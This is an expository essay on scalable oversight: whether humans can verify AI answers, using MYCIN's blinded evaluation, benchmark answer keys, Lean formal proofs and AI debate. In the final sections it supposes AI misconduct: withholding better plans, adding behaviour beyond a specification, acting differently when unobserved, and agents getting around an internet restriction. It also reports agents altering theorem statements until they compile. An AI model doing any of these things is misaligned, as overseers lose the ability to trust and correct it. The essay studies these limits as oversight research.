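
Baskar and colleagues treat a successful objection as a sign that an explanation was intelligible. In their medical example, a program classified a chest X-ray as not showing Covid, partly because the probability of cloudy areas in the lungs was low. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation had missed a cloudy area in the upper right lung that was consistent with the disease. The explanation was specific enough for the radiologist to dispute. But the radiologist could also check it against the X-ray, using skills learned long before the program existed. A grandmaster's objection to a move that only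 AlphaZero would have played may be wrong even if everything he knows about chess supports it.

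## Can people check reasoning they could not have produced?

People can sometimes check an answer without any idea how to find it. Whether they can depends mostly on the question. A grandmaster, for example, may have no way of judging a move that only AlphaZero would play.

### Finding 89 and 97

To find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to make 8,633, someone could try dividing it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first that works is 89, the 24th prime, which goes in 97 times. Someone who already has the pair can check it with one multiplication, however it was found. For a number hundreds of digits long, a computer can still do the multiplication in an instant, but dividing by every prime in turn would take longer than the age of the universe.

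Now suppose the claim is that 8,641 has no such pair. This is true, but whoever makes the claim has no pair to hand over. A checker who knows only how to divide has to try the same 24 primes, which is all the work the finder did. (Mathematicians have devised short proofs that a number is prime, but following one takes a good deal more than multiplication.)

Factoring is easy to check because people can test the answer directly. The same is true of a timetable without clashes, a password, or an input that makes a program crash. Nobody can directly test the claim that a program never crashes, that no cheaper timetable exists, or that a pension fund will last forty years.

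Long calculations are often nearly as hard to check as to do. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025), which tested language models on physics problems, reports that experts often had to work through a solution in detail themselves to find the errors in a long chain of reasoning. An overseer who couldn't have done such a calculation would therefore often be unable to check it.

### MYCIN and nine human prescribers

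A prescription for meningitis is also hard to check. Physicians have to treat the patient before the laboratory identifies the organism, and two specialists may sensibly choose different drugs. The MYCIN team therefore tested the program by comparing its prescriptions with people's, and left its explanations out of the test.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) used the records of ten patients with infectious meningitis. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods had picked difficult and varied cases, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed for every patient from a written summary. The human prescribers could consult any books for as long as they liked. The treatments the patients had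 actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. For each case, each judge wrote their own prescription, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as approval.

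| Prescriber | Approvals (of 80) | Cases approved by most judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (range) | 34–50 | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Physicians who treated the patients | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but by only two approvals over the best specialist, so the result shows that it performed at the specialists' level rather than above it. The judges saw no explanation from MYCIN that could have persuaded them. An earlier test, on blood infections, had also gone well, but Yu and his colleagues found it hard to interpret because the judges could have been biased by knowing which advice came from the computer.

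The judges rejected 35 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions and, on average, 44.5 per cent of the faculty specialists'. They also disagreed a good deal with one another. In one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin alone. The other four judges would have added a second drug, chloramphenicol, and rated penicillin alone as unacceptable. In another case, most judges agreed with MYCIN that the patient should start treatment for tuberculosis, but two rejected that treatment. No prescriber could have satisfied all eight judges. Yu and his colleagues thought routine cases would have produced more agreement.

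The last column of the table doesn't depend on the judges' opinions, because the laboratory eventually identified the organisms. But it doesn't show who prescribed best either, because it doesn't penalize unnecessary drugs. The treating physicians never missed an organism, partly because they gave two or three drugs to eight of the ten patients. Six of those eight needed only one drug or none.

The study covered only ten cases, though each judge still had to rate 100 prescriptions. Its results gave physicians a reason to take MYCIN's advice on meningitis seriously, which none of MYCIN's explanations could have done. But physicians could not tell from the results whether MYCIN's prescription for a particular patient was a bad one.

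### When the answer key is wrong

Blinded comparison assumes that the judges know enough to recognise good advice. If MYCIN had been better at meningitis cases than all eight specialists who judged it, it would have lost marks wherever they wrongly disagreed with it.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems from experts across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. To make marking easy, the organisers reworded the problems so that each answer was a number, or a list of numbers, that was hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web.

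At first, the organisers marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. They went back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra had been right in every one of these cases.

Some invented figures show when a disagreement should cast doubt on the key. Suppose the experts' key is right on 900 of 1,000 problems and a model is right on 980, with their mistakes unrelated and never producing the same wrong answer. The model matches the key on 882 problems, so it scores 88 per cent, ten points too low. It disagrees with the key on the other 118:

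- On 98, the model is right and the key is wrong.
- On 18, the key is right and the model is wrong.
- On 2, both are wrong.

The model is therefore right in 83 per cent of the disagreements. If it were right on only 500 of the 1,000 problems, it would disagree with the key 550 times and be right in 50 of those, or 9 per cent. The key works fairly well for marking a weak model but becomes misleading as the model improves.

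Chandra and his colleagues could settle their disagreements because the experts could rework the calculations and find their own mistakes, without having to accept Astra's answer on trust. The four judges who wanted a second drug for meningococcal meningitis had no calculation to redo. If a problem were far beyond the experts, they would have two answers and no way to choose between them.

A wrong answer key can also go unnoticed when the model gives the same wrong answer. This could happen because some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so an expert and the model could share a mistake. They are unlikely to reach the same complicated number through separate mistakes.

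The one problem that no agent solved was, like factoring 8,633, easier to set than to solve. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The problem's author had started with the equation, while the agents had to work backwards. (The solution also depended on a slightly loose reading of the question, so it wasn't an entirely fair test.) An overseer can set problems that she couldn't solve herself in the same way. For example, she can multiply two large primes and ask the model for the factors, and she will know the correct answer however much better than her the model is. Unfortunately, few of the questions that a minister or a physician needs answered can be built from a known answer.

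### A theorem that nobody had digested

Mathematicians can sometimes use a computer to check a proof. They write the theorem, its definitions and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or an earlier step. The check requires no insight into the proof, and no step can be justified by calling it obvious. A proof that is very hard to find can still be easy to check this way, just as it is easier to check the factors of 8,633 than to find them.

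OpenAI used Lean for its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on 6 October 2026. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture as, roughly, the claim that problems with many constraints to satisfy at once can be extremely hard even to approximate poorly. In a unique game, each of many variables takes one of *k* values. Each constraint links two variables, and each value of one allows only one value of the other. The conjecture implies, for example, that if *k* is large enough, it is NP-hard to tell games where 99 per cent of the constraints can be satisfied at once from games where no more than 1 per cent can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

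*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written the day after the release, reported that apparently almost none of OpenAI's new proofs had yet been understood by any human. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for many years towards proving one of the conjectures they proved. On her first reading, she found the paper so badly written that she thought nobody could read it without AI help, and she used Astra to assemble two of its basic claims from pieces scattered through the text. She found that the new code at the centre of the proof, which she called "some alien craziness", was unlike the ones her field had been using.

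One of the leading experts could not yet explain why the theorem was true, but the kernel had already verified that it followed from the axioms. MYCIN's ten cases could only show that its prescriptions were probably good. A checked proof leaves no such uncertainty about its theorem, whatever the reader thinks of OpenAI or of AI in general.

The rest of the release shows why this is useful. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that Lean versions accompanied many but not all of the proofs. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated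 an argument in one of them, and that the other two relied on it. Lean's kernel will not accept a step that depends on a wrong sign, which human readers can miss for years.

In one case, mathematicians had a correct formal proof of a result while their informal proof was still wrong. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and another AI system, Aristotle, formalized in Lean. Afterwards, the mathematicians noticed an error in a key step of the draft. The step needed a rule that never sent two different inputs to the same output, but ChatGPT's rule sometimes did. This baffled them because the formal proof was already finished. When they translated the Lean back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty rule with one that worked.

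### But is it the right theorem?

The kernel checks the proof against the theorem as written in Lean. Suppose someone wants to prove that 8,633 is the product of two smaller whole numbers, but writes only that there are whole numbers *a* and *b* such that *a* × *b* = 8,633. The kernel will accept a proof that gives 1 and 8,633. That proof is valid, but the statement should have required both numbers to be greater than 1.

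*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes AI-written Lean files that Lean accepted without errors but that did not contain the theorem. In the first run, all five files were empty. Another file defined a congruent number, a concept from number theory, as "True". One had a correct definition but no theorem, and one proved only one direction of an "if and only if" statement. The one-direction proof is probably the most dangerous, because everything in the file is correct and a reader has to notice what is missing.

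Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often such mismatches occur. They had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced a version that compiled for 87.2 per cent of them, but two language models acting as judges accepted only 57.7 per cent as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that the agent had mistranslated at least 54 of the 227. Letting the agent revise its work after seeing Lean's error messages greatly increased the number of statements that compiled. However, nearly half of the additional statements failed the test of meaning, so an agent that revises a theorem until it compiles may change what the theorem says.

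Newer models are much better at this. GPT-5.2 accepted 83 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 83 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's. A closer review of the 54 it rejected found only four real mistranslations. Most of the other rejections were GPT-5.2's errors, so a weaker judge had again marked down better work. Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly reviewing its own work. But some evidence doesn't depend on its opinion, since Lean proved that nine pairs of translations with different grades were equivalent.

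Textbook statements are fairly short, but a research theorem may rest on dozens of definitions, any of which could contain a mistake. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a careful check. Language models had written all the Lean code for a theorem in quantum complexity theory. The team then read the main statement and every definition it relied on, down to Lean's built-in concepts, with help from an author of the original mathematics. They looked for a conclusion that was too weak or an assumption that should not have been there. They also confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms and left no step unproved.

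This is still far less work than checking the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post about an earlier OpenAI release, points out that a reader who wants to check the translations has twelve statements to examine instead of 249 pages. That comparison slightly understates the work, because the reader also has to examine the definitions behind the statements. But people can do this work without understanding the proof. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that once they have verified the statement, the correctness of the proof depends only on the kernel.

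People can check a formal statement more easily if they already know what it should mean. Researchers had studied the Unique Games Conjecture for more than twenty years, so many of them could recognise a faulty version. The mathematician Paul Erdős stated his problem 728 more vaguely. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that his intended meaning was unclear when an AI system first proved a version of it, and that the system later proved another. Lean can't be used to determine which version Erdős intended. Outside mathematics, vague wording is normal. "The patient should recover" and "the fund should be safe" would each require many decisions before anyone could write them in Lean, and a model that helped make those decisions could leave out an important one.

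### Two models and a weaker judge

If nobody can state a claim formally, an overseer might let one model criticise another. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than either. A judge who couldn't check a whole argument might still be able to check the point on which the two sides disagree.

Suppose a judge needs the total of 1,024 receipts but has no time to add them. One model gives £51,300 and the other gives £51,400. The judge asks each for separate totals for the first 512 receipts and the last 512. If a model's two figures don't add up to its own total, it loses. Otherwise, the models' figures must differ for at least one half, and the judge asks them to split that half in the same way. After ten rounds, they differ on a single receipt. The judge can then find out which model is wrong by reading that receipt, having done only a few small additions.

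Early experiments with language models in somewhat similar conditions were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked two-choice questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. After a debate, model judges were right 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without help. The judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, either by having them write several arguments and keeping the most convincing one or by having them revise an argument after criticism.

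But the debaters could quote the story, and the judges could check which quotations were genuine. Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), tested debate on a wider range of tasks, again with weaker models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone. On mathematics, programming and logic problems, where the judge could see everything the debaters could, the results were mixed, and debate often gave no clear gain over the judge answering alone.

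The difference makes sense because a quotation can supply a fact the judge lacks, but two conflicting accounts of a proof may not help a judge who can't follow the proof.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) later tested bigger gaps in ability. It used Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players, to estimate how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a stronger model. At a gap of 400 points, where the weaker of two chess players would expect to score about one point in eleven games, oversight succeeded in an estimated 51.7 per cent of cases in the debate game. This was by far the best result among the four games tested. The estimate for finding hidden flaws in computer code was 10.0 per cent. The estimates fell further when the stronger model's advantage grew.

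*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people judged disputed claims about Covid-19 more accurately after two AI advisers had argued opposite sides than after hearing from one. A good deal of published evidence was available on these claims, so the adviser arguing the correct side could cite it.

Debate can fail even if one side is honest and right. In a 400-step proof, for example, the honest model may be confident that the conclusion is false but unable to find the faulty step. Its opponent can then defend each step in turn, and the judge hears 400 reasonable answers. With the receipts, the honest model could always find the wrong half because every disagreement about a total had to come from one half or the other, but many arguments can't be divided that way.

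Both debaters may also be wrong in the same way. Zhang and colleagues warn that different language models tend to make related errors, and two copies of the same model presumably share even more. If neither debater has noticed that a receipt is a forgery, the judge won't hear about it.

### A pension plan on the minister's desk

The minister with the forty-year pension plan could use all of these methods, each for a different part of the decision.

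Economists could test the model as Yu and his colleagues tested MYCIN. They could mix its forecasts with those of human experts, remove the names, and score them all against what happened. The minister would learn how good the model generally is at forecasts of up to a few years, because the outcomes of longer ones would not yet be known. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which looks for faults over many cases and changes the system. A track record is well suited to systemic oversight. It would help the minister decide whether to use the model at all, or when to stop using it, but she would still have to guess whether this particular plan is good.

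A model's track record also needs to include its failures. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by an advisory group of mathematicians, asks companies that announce many results at once to disclose how many comparable problems their models tried and failed to solve. OpenAI published figures on attempted problems with its October release. Without such figures, a reader would know that a model had solved 372 problems but not whether it had tried 400 or 40,000.

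A formal proof could establish that the fund will never run out of money if births, wages and investment returns stay within stated ranges. The minister could rely on that result completely, and her staff would not have to check thousands of pages of arithmetic. She would still have to ask whether the ranges were sensible, which is most of what she wanted to know.

A debate might help her there. If an opposing model produced the objection that this year's birth rate was already outside the range, she could look up the figure in a minute. But if the two models gave different predictions of how people would respond to a later retirement age, neither might be able to give her decisive evidence, and she could end up preferring the more eloquent argument.

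The methods work better together, since a debate about what a formal statement leaves out is narrower than a debate about a whole plan. But they all examine an answer, and an overseer may also worry about the model's conduct. A sound plan may be worse than another that the model found but withheld. A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification without showing whether the model added something the specification never mentions. A good test record doesn't establish how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it, and two debaters could both avoid a subject neither had reason to raise.

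You also can't tell from a correct answer what the model did to find it. Chandra and colleagues cut off the agents' internet access in half of their tests. They couldn't use the scores to check whether any agent had got around the restriction, because an agent that looked something up could give the same right answer as one that worked it out. They had to search the agents' logs instead, and the automated search found no escapes.
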